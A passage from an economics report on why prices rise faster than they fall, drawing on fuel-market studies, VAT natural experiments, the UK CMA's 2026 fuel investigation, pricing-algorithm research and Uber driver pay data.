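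Sellers may also have cost-based reasons to raise prices faster than they cut them. If costs rise because fuel is scarce, a station that keeps its old price may sell out before the next delivery, so it raises the price to slow sales. Keeping the old price is less risky when costs fall, because a station can usually hold a little extra fuel for a few days. British retailers raised prices in March 2026 partly to protect their stocks, which fits this account.

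If fear of running out causes the asymmetry, it should be strongest when stocks are low and fade when tanks are full. It should also appear at the wholesale stage, where sellers hold large stocks. But Remer notes that studies have often rejected asymmetry there, so this fear is unlikely to be the main explanation for petrol in normal times.

Sellers sometimes make a weaker argument, that when costs fall they must first sell the fuel they bought at the old, higher cost. By the same reasoning, they would wait to raise prices until they had sold the fuel they bought at a lower cost. But according to a 2009 guide from an American trade group that Remer cites, stations set prices by replacement cost, meaning the current wholesale price. A station that uses replacement cost when costs rise and original purchase cost when they fall is choosing whichever rule favours it.

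Changing a price can also cost money, for example in staff time and new labels. Ball and Mankiw (1994) showed how this can combine with inflation to produce asymmetry. Suppose a shop sells a pan, and inflation raises its ideal price by 4% a year. If a cost cut lowers the ideal price by 2%, the shop can do nothing, and inflation will close the gap within six months. If a cost rise raises the ideal price by 2%, waiting six months doubles the gap to about 4%. The shop therefore has more reason to change its price after a cost rise than after a cost cut.

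This explanation predicts more asymmetry when inflation is high, and the reverse pattern when prices in general are falling. Lewis objects that it cannot explain petrol prices, because short-term changes in petrol costs are far larger than inflation. At 2% inflation, a price of 110p would rise by only about 0.04p a week, while wholesale costs can move by several pence. The explanation is more plausible for groceries, but the American supermarket data showed many small price increases and few small cuts even in periods without inflation.

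### Edgeworth cycles

In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut each other in small steps and then raise their prices together. Suppose a station's fuel costs stay at 100p while its price jumps from 100p to 110p in a day, then falls by 1p a day for ten days. A chart of the price looks like rockets and feathers, even though the station's costs never changed.

Maskin and Tirole (1988) showed how competition could produce this pattern. Two sellers take turns setting prices, and each slightly undercuts the other to win its customers. Once the price reaches cost, neither makes a profit. Both want the price to rise, but each would prefer the other to move first, because the first to raise its price loses customers until the other follows. Eventually one raises its price, the other follows with a price just below that, and the undercutting starts again. The timing of the increase has to be unpredictable,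 since a seller who knew that its rival would always move first would wait.

Costs still affect a cycle by changing when the price jumps. The table shows prices at a station that follows one fixed rule: cut the price by 1p a day until it equals cost, then raise it to 10p above cost. The price starts at 105p, and the cost changes just before day 1.

| Day | Cost stays at 100p | Cost rises to 103p | Cost falls to 97p |
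|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104p | 104p | 104p |
| 2 | 103p | 103p | 103p |
| 3 | 102p | 113p | 102p |
| 4 | 101p | 112p | 101p |
| 5 | 100p | 111p | 100p |
| 6 | 110p | 110p | 99p |
| 7 | 109p | 109p | 98p |
| 8 | 108p | 108p | 97p |
| 9 | 107p | 107p | 107p |

By day 5, someone who buys a litre a day has paid 33p extra because of the cost rise but would have saved nothing from the cost fall. By day 8, the saving has also reached 33p. Both totals are still 33p when the full cycle ends on day 11, an average of exactly 3p a day. The station has therefore passed on both changes in full, but an auditor who stopped at day 5 would report a severe asymmetry.

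To avoid this mistake, an auditor has to compare the actual price with the price the cycle would have produced anyway, as the first column of prices does. Noel (2009), in *Do retail gasoline prices respond asymmetrically to cost shocks?*, found that the cycles were a significant cause of the asymmetry in Toronto but did not explain all of it. An earlier version of the study, *Do Gasoline Prices Respond Asymmetrically to Cost Shocks?*, called covert collusion unlikely but said that sellers' ability to coordinate the jumps might play a role. It also estimated that drivers could spend up to 7.7% less by following simple rules about when to buy.

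Lewis and Noel compared 33 American cities that had cycles with 39 that did not, using daily prices from January 2004 to August 2005. They modelled the undercutting and the jumps separately and let the cost affect both the size of each price change and the chance of a jump. In cities without cycles, prices took about three weeks to reflect a cost rise almost fully and nearly six weeks to reflect a fall. In cities with cycles, prices took five days to reflect a rise and seven to nine days to reflect a fall, depending on the size of the change. The remaining asymmetry came largely from the cycle itself and disappeared once a full cycle had passed.

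A city with cycles could therefore fail an asymmetry test even though its drivers receive cost cuts much sooner than drivers elsewhere. Five days after a cost cut, stations in every city with cycles had passed on a larger share of it than stations in any city without them. Lewis and Noel found that the number of stations per person and the presence of independent chains explained far less of this difference than the cycles did.

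### Can software recognize a cycle?

An auditor with millions of prices needs an automatic way to find cycles, and a common one is to take the median of each station's daily price changes. This median is usually close to zero for a station without cycles. In the example with a constant cost, it is −1p because the price falls on ten days out of eleven.

Holt and colleagues tested this and nine other methods against human judgement. Eight research assistants classified almost 70,000 charts, each showing one station's margin over three months. For New South Wales and Germany, a chart counted as cycling only if three assistants agreed. The assistants looked for repetition and ignored whether the rises were steeper than the falls. The table shows how often five of the methods matched the human labels, and how often always choosing the more common label would have matched them.

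| Method | Western Australia | New South Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the more common answer | 61.1% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Median daily change | 89.3% | 71.0% | 60.5% |
| Number of large price jumps | 90.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Fourier transform (looks for a regular rhythm) | 90.1% | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Neural network | 99.3% | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Neural network combined with simpler methods | 99.3% | 90.3% | 79.6% |

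In Germany, the median method did no better than declaring that no station had cycles. German cycles were less regular than Australian ones, and only about 30% of the charts that the assistants had labelled as cycling had a negative median change. The assistants disagreed with each other on about 38% of the German charts, so no method could have matched them perfectly. The best method needed only a few hundred labelled charts to do well, and labelling them would cost a few hundred dollars in student wages.

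The method used to identify price cycles can reverse the conclusion about whether drivers pay more. Based on human labels, margins at stations with price cycles were 2.39 Australian cents a litre higher than at other stations in Western Australia and 1.27 cents higher in New South Wales, but 0.47 euro cents lower in Germany. When Holt and colleagues instead identified German cycles by the number of large price jumps, margins looked 0.35 euro cents higher at stations with cycles. This method tends to select stations with volatile prices, which also have higher margins.

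Earlier studies disagree as well. Holt and colleagues list both Noel (2015) and Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor among the studies that found lower prices and margins where cycles occur. Noel studied a refinery fire that halted decades-old cycles within days, and Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor examined 355 American cities and found cycles mainly in the upper Midwest. Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak (2008), in *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited*, found little relation between average prices and cycling. By contrast, Holt and colleagues also cite research linking asymmetric pricing to price-fixing or concentrated markets. A cycle is therefore poor evidence of overcharging unless the auditor also measures average margins.

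A cycle also doesn't show whether sellers are competing. *Price Cycles and Price Leadership in Gasoline Markets* covers 110 markets in Ontario, where the big brands led the price jumps and independent stations undercut them. The brands might have been coordinating, or they might have been the first to give up on a price war that the independents were winning. Jumps on a fixed schedule fit less well with the competitive theory, which requires unpredictable timing, but they don't prove collusion. German prices rise every evening and fall during the day, and Holt and colleagues consider this more consistent with charging different prices to drivers who buy at different times.

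### Which explanations amount to exploitation?

Collusion around the old price fits the definition of one-directional exploitation most clearly, because the sellers choose not to pass on a saving. It may still be legal, because antitrust law generally punishes explicit communication, not silent imitation.

Search costs are harder to judge. Buyers lose money when stations take advantage of their not comparing prices, but each station acts alone and charges what its customers will accept. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether it is acceptable for a seller to profit from what its customers don't know. Sellers could also argue that they earn little while costs are rising, as in Lewis's model, so high margins afterwards may only bring their average profit back to normal. To check this, an auditor would need margins over several rises and falls in costs. The same reasoning applies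 to local market power when it depends on search costs.

Search costs could also lead pricing software that pursues only profit to settle on slow price cuts, with no collusion involved.

Fear of running out of stock and the cost of changing prices can explain the asymmetry without exploitation if they are large enough to account for the buyer's loss. So can an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps and then raise prices sharply, if each seller follows a rule that treats cost rises and falls alike. If the sellers secretly agree on when to raise prices, the cycle is exploitation, but the price chart may look the same.

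An auditor cannot always separate search from collusion by outputs alone either. Lewis could tell them apart because he expected collusion to collapse suddenly, at different times in different places. But a disciplined group of sellers could lower its focal price by 2p a week, and every station's price would follow the path the search model predicts. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know how many drivers were checking other stations' prices, or whether the sellers had been talking to each other.

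## What do natural experiments and company records add?

Natural experiments can show that sellers respond unequally to cost changes of the same size, and company records can partly explain why. In a natural experiment, an event outside the sellers' control changes costs for some sellers but not others. Company records show what sellers paid, how much stock they held and what their managers were thinking when they set prices.

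### Why a temporary tax cut is a cleaner test

Market costs rarely rise and fall by equal amounts for similar reasons, and an auditor has to estimate when each change reached the seller. A tax that a government cuts and later restores avoids most of these problems. The law sets the exact amount and date, and every seller of the product faces the same change in both directions. For a tax on sales, such as value added tax (VAT), the amount due depends on when the seller sells, so having old stock doesn't justify a slow price cut. A tax change also doesn't disrupt supplies, although customers may stock up just before the tax goes back up.

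Similar products whose tax did not change can also serve as a comparison group. Suppose haircut prices fall by 6% after a tax cut on haircuts alone, while manicure prices rise by 1%. If the two prices would otherwise have moved together, the tax cut lowered haircut prices by about 7%. Wages and rents affect both trades, so the comparison removes their effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and they usually check that the two prices moved together before the tax changed.

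### Finnish hairdressers

Finland cut VAT on hairdressing from 22% to 8% in January 2007, as part of a European trial of lower taxes on labour-intensive services. In January 2012 it put hairdressers back on the standard rate. The reduced and standard rates had each risen by one point in the meantime, so the tax went from 9% to 23%. The cut and the increase were therefore both 14 points.

*What Goes Up May Not Come Down* (Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues, 2020) compared hairdressers' prices with those of beauty salons, which do similar work but paid the standard VAT rate throughout. If hairdressers had passed on the tax changes in full, the price of a haircut would have fallen by 11.5% in 2007 and risen by 12.8% in 2012. Prices actually responded about twice as strongly to the increase as to the cut. In an earlier study of the cut alone, *More and Cheaper Haircuts After VAT Cut?* (2015), Tuomas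 Kosonen estimated that hairdressers passed on only about half of it. Together, the two results imply that hairdressers passed on most or all of the 2012 increase.

In a simplified example, a haircut costs €36.60, including €6.60 of VAT at 22%. When the rate drops to 8%, full pass-through would lower the price to €32.40, but the hairdresser passes on half the saving and charges €34.50. The hairdresser now keeps €31.94 after tax instead of €30. If the rate then returns to 22% and the hairdresser passes on the whole increase, the price becomes €38.97, which is €2.37 more than the customer originally paid at the same tax rate.

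In the fuel examples, the price eventually caught up with the cost. Among Finnish hairdressers, the asymmetry was still there several years later, so the amount passed on differed as well as the speed. Hairdressers' profits and markups also ended up higher, so an unrecorded cost is unlikely to have absorbed the saving.

The Finnish evidence comes from one VAT cut and one VAT increase, and the economy was much weaker in 2012 than in 2007. Anything else that changed beauty salons' prices in either year would distort the comparison. Benzarti and colleagues also examined all VAT changes in the European Union from 1996 to 2015 and found a similar degree of asymmetry. The Finnish result is therefore less likely to be a coincidence, but the wider comparison is less controlled because governments often change VAT when the economy is weak.

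### Temporary fuel tax cuts

Illinois and Indiana suspended a 5% sales tax on petrol after prices spiked in the spring of 2000. Earlier laws fixed the dates for the tax's return, so the states did not choose them in response to the petrol market. Doyle and Samphantharak (2008), in *$2.00 Gas!*, compared daily prices at individual stations with prices in neighbouring states. Prices fell by 3% when the tax was suspended and rose by 4% when it returned. Removing a 5% tax would lower the price by 4.8% if stations passed on the full cut, so about 63% of the cut and 80% of the increase reached drivers. The gap between these shares is smaller than for Finnish haircuts, and because the 3% and 4% are rounded, the true gap could be even smaller.

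The comparison with neighbouring states has two possible flaws. If the original price spike was larger in Illinois and Indiana, prices there would have fallen further even without the tax cut, and the comparison would wrongly attribute part of that fall to the tax cut. Doyle and Samphantharak also found some evidence that when the tax returned, prices rose at stations up to an hour's drive into the neighbouring states. Such increases would make the comparison understate the effect of the tax. An auditor can repeat the calculation without the stations near the border.

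Germany's fuel tax cut shows how easily one half of such an experiment, the tax's return, can become unusable. From June to August 2022, the government cut fuel tax by about 35 cents a litre for petrol and 17 cents for diesel, including VAT. Fuest, Neumeier and Stöhlker (2022), at the ifo Institute, compared German and French prices during the first weeks and estimated that about 85% of the petrol cut and all of the diesel cut reached drivers. But on 1 September, the
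day the German tax returned, France raised its own fuel rebate from 18 to 30 cents a litre, so French prices were no longer a usable comparison. The German tax is also due before fuel reaches the station, so stations began June with stock taxed at the old rate. A sales tax, like those in Illinois and Indiana, doesn't have that problem.

### What a tax change cannot show about motive

These studies help support the claim that costs do not explain an asymmetry, but they reveal little about why sellers behave as they do. A hairdresser who keeps half of a tax cut may be taking advantage of customers who don't compare prices, or may have been close to bankruptcy. Benzarti and colleagues found that firms with low profit margins were more likely to respond asymmetrically. This fits struggling shops using the tax cut to restore their profits better than it fits market power, which usually produces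 high margins, though a firm's margin doesn't establish its owner's reasons.

The results are also averages for a whole trade, so they can't show whether a particular seller exploits customers. They can't isolate the effect of pricing software either, because the tax applies whether a person or a program sets the price. An auditor could compare sellers that use the software with sellers that don't, before and after the same tax change, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

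Publicity is another reason for caution. Tax cuts are in the news, so customers know roughly how much they should save. Few hear about a 10p fall in the wholesale price, so a seller who passes on most of a tax cut may still keep the savings when its own costs fall.

### What the UK regulator learned from company accounts

The CMA's investigation of fuel prices in 2026 is a rare chance to compare public data with private records from the same months. Oil prices jumped after US and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February. In March, the CMA said that the information it needed to analyse retailers' profits thoroughly was not public and that it would have to issue formal notices to get it. Its power to issue them comes from a 2024 Act and took effect in January 2025, according to the CMA's *Road fuel price data scheme* (2023). Legal powers still depend on compliance, and the case record of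 the CMA's *Road fuel market study* includes penalties on Asda in 2023 for failing to comply with information notices.

In its report of 1 May, the CMA (2026) first calculated spreads from pump prices and wholesale benchmarks for the same week, as an outsider might:

| Fuel | Spread at the end of February | Lowest point, mid-March | Week of 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 12.0p | 0.8p | 13.9p |
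| Diesel | 11.4p | −10.1p | 26.8p |

On these figures, before other costs, retailers lost 10p a litre on diesel in mid-March and earned 27p a litre five weeks later. But in their accounts, the average margin across petrol and diesel together was close to the 2025 average of 10.7p in March, and 11.3p in April. The swing in the spread came largely from the delay between buying fuel and selling it.

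Averaging the spread over several weeks didn't solve the problem. From March to the week of 20 April, the diesel spread averaged 5.3p, compared with 15.6p over the year before the conflict. Retailers' margins were about as high as in 2025, when they were historically high, but an outsider might have concluded from the spread that they had fallen sharply. Lag errors cancel only when costs return to about where they began, and in April costs were still far above that level.

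Company accounts contain errors too. In May, the CMA said that five retailers' margins had risen in March. In its June report, it removed one of the five because corrected figures showed that the retailer's margin had fallen. One correction made around that time concerned only three days at the end of March that belonged to a different accounting period. When prices move this fast, a few days can change whether a monthly margin rises or falls.

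Of the 12 retail businesses in the June figures, eight had lower margins in March and nine had higher margins in April. Sellers who are equally slow to raise and cut prices would produce this pattern, but so would sellers who deliberately delayed price cuts. The CMA wrote that April's high prices could reflect volatile wholesale costs or "feathering", and that it could not yet tell which.

### Did shortages explain the rise in March?

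Pump prices began to rise at the same time as wholesale prices, although the more expensive fuel would typically have taken about two weeks to reach customers. A benchmark cost with a two-week lag stayed low for the first half of March while pump prices climbed, which looks like profiteering to a driver.

Retailers told the CMA that they had raised prices to slow demand and protect stocks. Because that explanation serves their interests, the CMA checked it against other records. At the four largest supermarkets, sales jumped in the first week of the conflict, deliveries rose more slowly and stocks fell. Internal documents also showed that managers considered sales and stock levels when they set prices.

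One retailer then accidentally ran an experiment when it cut petrol and diesel prices by several pence a litre in late March. It probably had a temporary cost advantage, because it bought fuel on terms that delayed the effect of wholesale price rises and had received more fuel than its supermarket rivals early in the crisis. Its rivals didn't follow, its sales surged, several of its pumps ran out of fuel, and it raised prices again on 28 and 29 March. This is only one case, but it supports the claim that a retailer could not easily keep its prices low that month. It doesn't show that the whole price increase was necessary, since a shortage also lets sellers earn more per litre, and this retailer's own margin rose in March despite the price cut.

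The records also included an explanation unrelated to the conflict. Another retailer with a higher margin said it had decided around November or December 2025 to aim for higher margins and recover money it had invested in its stations. An outsider who saw only its pump prices could not have distinguished that decision from an attempt to profit from the crisis.

### Passive pricing and the slow fall

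The CMA says most retailers use passive pricing, meaning they follow competitors' local prices instead of responding promptly to their own costs or cutting prices to win customers. The retailer that ran out of fuel had also done this at the start of the crisis, raising its prices in line with its competitors' even though its own costs were slower to rise.

Passive pricing could make prices rise faster than they fall ("rockets and feathers") even if each seller's rule is neutral. Suppose every station in a town matches its neighbours' prices and earns 10p a litre. If the cost rises by 15p, they all lose 5p on each litre, so one soon raises its price by 15p and the others follow. If the cost then falls by 15p, they all earn 25p, and none of them is under pressure to cut its price first. Each station copies increases and decreases equally fast, but the town's price rises quickly and falls slowly.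 A test of how one station responds to its neighbours would not detect this asymmetry.

The CMA's evidence on individual retailers is mixed. The retailer whose margin rose by 4p in June, after a matching drop in March, ended up 3.4p above its 2025 average, so its May margin had been slightly below that average. A second retailer's margin rose by 4.3p in June, from about its 2025 average. Supermarkets' average margin fell from 10.7p in May to 10.4p in June, while the average for other retailers rose from 11.3p to 12.0p. The CMA was most concerned about these other retailers, some of which had gained a cost advantage as diesel got cheaper but had not used it to undercut their rivals.

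Petrol and diesel also show how a simple comparison with crude oil can point to the wrong fuel. In May and June, the cost of the crude oil in a litre of either fuel fell by 10p. Pump prices fell by only 6p for petrol but by 23p for diesel, which had much further to fall. Part of diesel's drop came from an 11p fall in its refining spread, the difference between the crude oil price and the wholesale price. An outsider might have suspected petrol retailers of keeping a saving, but diesel's retail spread was the one that stayed high when measured with the two-week lag in the CMA's August report.

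Diesel is therefore the closer of the two to the "rockets and feathers" pattern, because its price rose ahead of lagged costs in March and was slow to follow them down. The CMA's evidence suggests that shortages contributed to the fast rise and weak competition to the slow fall. Supply may also have affected the fall, since one retailer's documents linked a nationwide price cut in June to better availability. The CMA said only that responses to lower diesel costs "may have been more delayed".

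The CMA also found no evidence that retailers had actively changed their pricing strategies to take advantage of the crisis. This counts against a new plan to profit from the conflict, but a retailer can keep the same passive strategy for years and still gain from it whenever costs fall. In that case, no internal document would record a decision to exploit anyone. The CMA remained concerned about weak competition and sustained high margins.

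The CMA promised to return to the question in an autumn report, with a longer run of data and estimates of each retailer's own purchasing lag, but that report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. After a spike in October, petrol fell from 171.89p to 155.69p a litre in November, the largest monthly fall since the RAC, a motoring organisation, began keeping records in 2000 (Young, 2026, *Petrol prices fall 16p in November in biggest monthly drop on record*). Diesel fell from 198.61p to 188.60p. Petrol had risen by 20p in March and diesel by 40p, but comparing those rises with November's falls can't show whether retailers' pricing is asymmetric unless the wholesale changes were similar. The RAC expected retailers to keep cutting prices over the following weeks, which suggests that drivers had not yet received the full saving.

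### Portugal's regulator used a longer record

Portugal's energy regulator, ERSE, studied the same price shock at the request of the environment and energy minister and published its findings on 14 August 2026. Euronews' *Fuel prices study says there is no profiteering by operators* (2026) reports that the study's main aim was to test for rockets and feathers. ERSE compared pump prices from January 2023 to late July 2026 with international prices for refined petrol and diesel, which it found to be a better guide than crude oil prices. It concluded that the international refined-fuel prices explained most of the movement in pump prices, and it found no evidence of profiteering.

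The first conclusion alone doesn't establish the second, because a pump price can follow its benchmark closely for years and still fall more slowly than it rises. The seller in the earlier example, who passed on 70% of a cost rise but only 30% of a fall in the first week, always ended up at cost plus 10p. A chart of several years would show the price and the cost moving together, yet a weekly buyer lost 16p each time the cost rose and fell by 10p.

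ERSE's three and a half years of data are better suited to a test for asymmetry than the four months in the CMA's August report, because they contain many more rises and falls. But repeating the exercise with weekly prices would give only about 186 observations, and Schild and Schweikert's simulations suggest that a threshold test would usually miss a moderate asymmetry in a record of that length.

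ERSE's reassurance rests largely on how pump prices moved with international prices, while the CMA's concerns what retailers decided and draws on their internal documents. ERSE saw no grounds for capping margins but recommended more transparency and supervision, according to Jornal Económico's *ERSE recomenda mais transparência e supervisão no mercado dos combustíveis* (2026). RTP's *ERSE deve ter "competência sancionatória" no mercado dos combustíveis* (2026) reported that in September the minister asked ERSE to develop its powers so that it could punish companies that break the sector's rules.

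### Which conclusions needed legal powers?

A dispute from before the conflict shows what evidence an outsider can gather. In December 2025, the AA, another motoring organisation, accused British retailers of "classic 'rocket and feather' pricing". According to The Independent (2025), the AA's evidence was that wholesale costs had fallen by more than 7p a litre since the third week of November, while the average pump price of petrol had fallen by two-thirds of a penny.

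The CMA's June report supports part of that accusation. Margins in December and January were higher than in the rest of 2025, and the CMA thought they had probably widened because wholesale prices moved while pump prices stayed fairly stable. But wholesale prices had spiked in late November, so the AA's starting point probably made the later fall look larger than it would have from an ordinary week. Company records added context that the AA could not have had. Several retailers had earned below-average margins or profits in the preceding months, and one said it had raised prices to rebuild its stocks after heavy sales in November.

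The same division appears in the CMA's conclusions about the 2026 shock:

| Conclusion | What public data could show | What the CMA's powers added |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale costs caused most of the rise in pump prices | Enough to reach it | Confirmation that average margins had barely changed in March |
| Diesel prices were slow to fall in May and June | Enough to suspect it, using an assumed lag | Information about individual retailers' purchasing lags |
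| Shortages contributed to the rise in March | Reports of empty pumps at most | Daily stocks, sales and deliveries |
| Margins stayed at or above their 2025 level | Only a rough and misleading spread | Retailers' monthly accounts |
| Retailers did not change strategy to exploit the crisis | Nothing reliable | Internal documents and answers to formal questions |

Public data were therefore enough to identify the fuel and the months that deserved investigation, although the CMA's wholesale benchmarks come from a commercial data provider and cost money. Claims about profit or the reasons for a price change required the retailers' own records.

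An investigation's published results do not give outsiders all the evidence the investigators had. The CMA shows individual retailers' margins without naming the retailers, so outsiders cannot match one retailer's 4p jump in June to the prices it reported to Fuel Finder. If the CMA also published the range of purchasing lags across the market, outsiders could at least replace the assumed two weeks with realistic values and check whether their suspicions still held.

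## What have outsiders shown about pricing algorithms and platforms?

Outsiders have shown that pricing software can raise a seller's margin, that a platform's share of each fare can grow at its drivers' expense, and that shoppers can see different prices for the same item at the same time. They have not yet shown that pricing software makes prices rise faster than they fall. No published study appears to have compared how the same sellers responded to rising and falling costs before and after adopting the software, although German fuel price data would allow this comparison.

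### Finding the software in the prices

According to the trade press, pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened to margins at the stations that adopted it. An early draft of the paper (2020) describes one product, Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. It takes in past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, sets the prices it predicts will earn the most profit, and learns from the resulting sales. An owner can give it another goal, such as keeping market share, or set a minimum price.

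Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred it from the prices. Two of them explain the method and give the main figures in a summary of the accepted article, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team looked for structural breaks in four habits that the software should change:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
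- how quickly it reacts when a rival changes its price
- how strongly its price responds to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responds to local weather

For each habit at each station, the team tested every week as a possible break and kept the one with the highest F-statistic, where splitting the record improved the fit most. This search finds a best week even at a station that changed nothing, so a single break is weak evidence of adoption. The team counted a station as an adopter only if the best weeks for at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

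The timing of the breaks is more persuasive than that percentage. If the four best weeks were scattered at random over a 200-week record, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at roughly a fifth of stations. But random breaks would not cluster in one period, and most of the observed breaks came in the summer of 2017. The method probably still mislabels some stations.

Selection was also a problem, because a manager who wants higher profits might buy the software and raise prices anyway, and a simple comparison would attribute the manager's own price increases to the software. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect a station's margin only through adoption. They used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters may subsidize or support new technology, leading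 stations to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their own managers or local conditions.

The instrument is invalid if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its pricing policy. The draft therefore also uses a second instrument, local broadband quality, because most of this software runs in the cloud. The estimated effect had the same sign but was about five times as large, which suggests that its direction is more certain than its size.

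Clark and Ershov, using the brand instrument, report that adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15%. Assad and colleagues found the increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the software only predicted demand or wholesale costs better, it should also have raised margins at stations without rivals, so the increase seems to come from weaker competition.

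In the draft, the researchers also found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. This would fit software that gradually learns not to undercut its rivals. The researchers stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any station brand or software company.

### Why a higher margin is not an asymmetry

The German study shows that the level of margins shifted over time. A station whose margin grows from 8 to 9.2 cents a litre, or 15%, may still pass on every cost change in full, in which case a test for asymmetric adjustment would not flag it.

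Slower price cuts could produce the same higher margin without changing the long-run markup. The earlier seller, who passes on 70% of a cost rise but only 30% of a fall in the first week, gains 1.6 cents each time the cost rises by a cent and falls back. If weekly cost changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 cents, falls average about 0.8 cents a week, so the average margin grows by about 1.3 cents. The 15% increase could therefore reflect a higher markup, slower cuts or both, and average margins aren't enough to tell which.

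Clark and Ershov do report one change that differs by direction. In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. Matching cuts this quickly may help keep prices high. A station that cuts its price by 2 cents hopes to win customers before its rivals respond. If they respond within minutes, it wins hardly any customers and earns 2 cents less on every litre, so it may stop cutting.

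The data for a proper before-and-after test exist. Asane-Otoo and Dannemann's station-by-station estimates use prices from 2014 to 2018, which include more than a year on each side of the summer of 2017, but they fitted one model to the whole period. An auditor could measure the buyer's loss from a cost rise and fall for the periods before and after that summer, then check whether the loss grew more at adopters than at other stations.

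However, the auditor would have to identify adopters differently, because one of the four habits is the response to crude oil prices. If a station counts as an adopter partly because that response changed, its response to costs will tend to look different afterwards, even if the change happened by chance. The number of price changes and the speed of reaction to rivals are safer markers. A station that reprices more often may respond faster to all cost changes, but that alone doesn't favour either increases or decreases.

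### How could software learn to cut prices slowly?

Software that pursues only profit could learn to adjust asymmetrically because waiting pays after a cost fall and not after a cost rise. Suppose a station normally sells 1,000 litres a day at 10p above cost. Its daily profit after a 10p cost change might look like this:

| Cost change | Leave the price alone | Change the price by 10p at once |
|---|---|---|
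| Rise from 100p to 110p | 1,100 litres × 0p = £0 | 1,000 litres × 10p = £100 |
| Fall from 110p to 100p | 900 litres × 20p = £180 | 1,000 litres × 10p = £100 |

Software that tries both responses will learn to raise the price immediately and delay the cut, even though nobody told it to treat the two differently. This result depends on how many customers leave. If customers bought 600 of the 1,000 litres elsewhere after the cost fell, waiting would earn only £80, and the same software would learn to cut the price at once. The reasoning is the same as in the search explanation for human sellers.

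Most simulations of such software use Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each price in each situation. After using a price, the program updates its score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score available next)

α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ controls how much future profit counts. A program with a high γ could also learn that customers leave gradually over several weeks, and so settle on a series of small price cuts. The formula has no term for fairness or for the direction of a cost change.

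Simulated learners have produced lopsided prices even when costs didn't change. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. When they had more prices to choose from, they increasingly settled into asymmetric cycles with prices above the competitive level. An auditor could mistake such a cycle for a slow response to falling costs, as with the Edgeworth cycles of human sellers.

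In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Q-learning algorithms that put a high weight on future profit charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak. If they also kept prices fixed when costs changed, buyers would not gain from falling costs or lose from rising ones, so the pricing would not favour either direction.

*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, October 2026) comes closer to the question because it changes costs. It simulated two competing sellers, loosely modelled on companies that sell access to AI models, whose unit cost dropped from 1.00 to 0.70. The sellers saw each other's prices after a delay of one or four periods, and could change their own prices every period or every third period. Each combination of conditions ran in 60 separately trained markets.

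When two identical sellers had the freshest information and could reprice every period, one passed on 55.6% of the cost cut and the other 44.0%. Under the study's demand formula, two sellers who each maximized their immediate profit would pass on about 94% if they could choose any price. But these sellers had to set prices in steps of 0.15, half the size of the cost cut, so a seller that held a steady price could pass on the cut only in multiples of 50%. Because the sellers were identical, the gap of nearly 12 points between them must come from chance in their training, and these percentages are therefore rough.

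Tadigotla mainly asked whether old information makes slow repricing better or worse for buyers. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.04. Buyers' average benefit in these markets was about 0.67, so a real effect of up to 6% in either direction remains plausible, and the result doesn't show that delays are harmless.

The simulation can't test for asymmetry because costs only fell. Suddenly raising the trained sellers' costs from 0.70 to 1.00 would not be a fair comparison either, since they had practised responding only to falls. A better experiment would train them on costs that move both ways, then compare their responses to a rise and a fall of the same size. Tadigotla notes that Ballestero used such training in a 2026 study of learners with randomly changing costs.

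Other recent simulations bear on whether the German explanation is realistic. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found that learners colluded less when they changed prices at different times, as real stations do. However, the timing made little difference when each learner could see its rival's current price. German stations can see rivals' current prices through the official portal, so their market resembles this second case, where the risk of collusion is higher.

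How quickly pricing software learns to collude is less clear. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a newer learning method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. If a station changed its price every hour, that would take nearly six years, compared with the year in the German draft. Software companies train their products on past data first, which could shorten the process. But Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and others in which Q-learners did not collude when they were trained outside the market where they later operated. The simulations show that profit-seeking software can weaken competition, but they are poor evidence of how quickly a commercial product would do so.

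### Uber's cut and drivers' pay

An auditor can compare the behaviour of the ride-hailing company Uber with a simple neutral rule, which fuel markets lack. In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, and the driver doesn't see the fare.

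Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined the change using drivers' legal right to a copy of the data Uber holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data for 258 drivers, whose records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically supplied 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

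They compared drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing using two definitions of working time. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver was available for work, including waiting. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut of a trip, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut of a trip, median | 25% | 29% |
| Pay per hour including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
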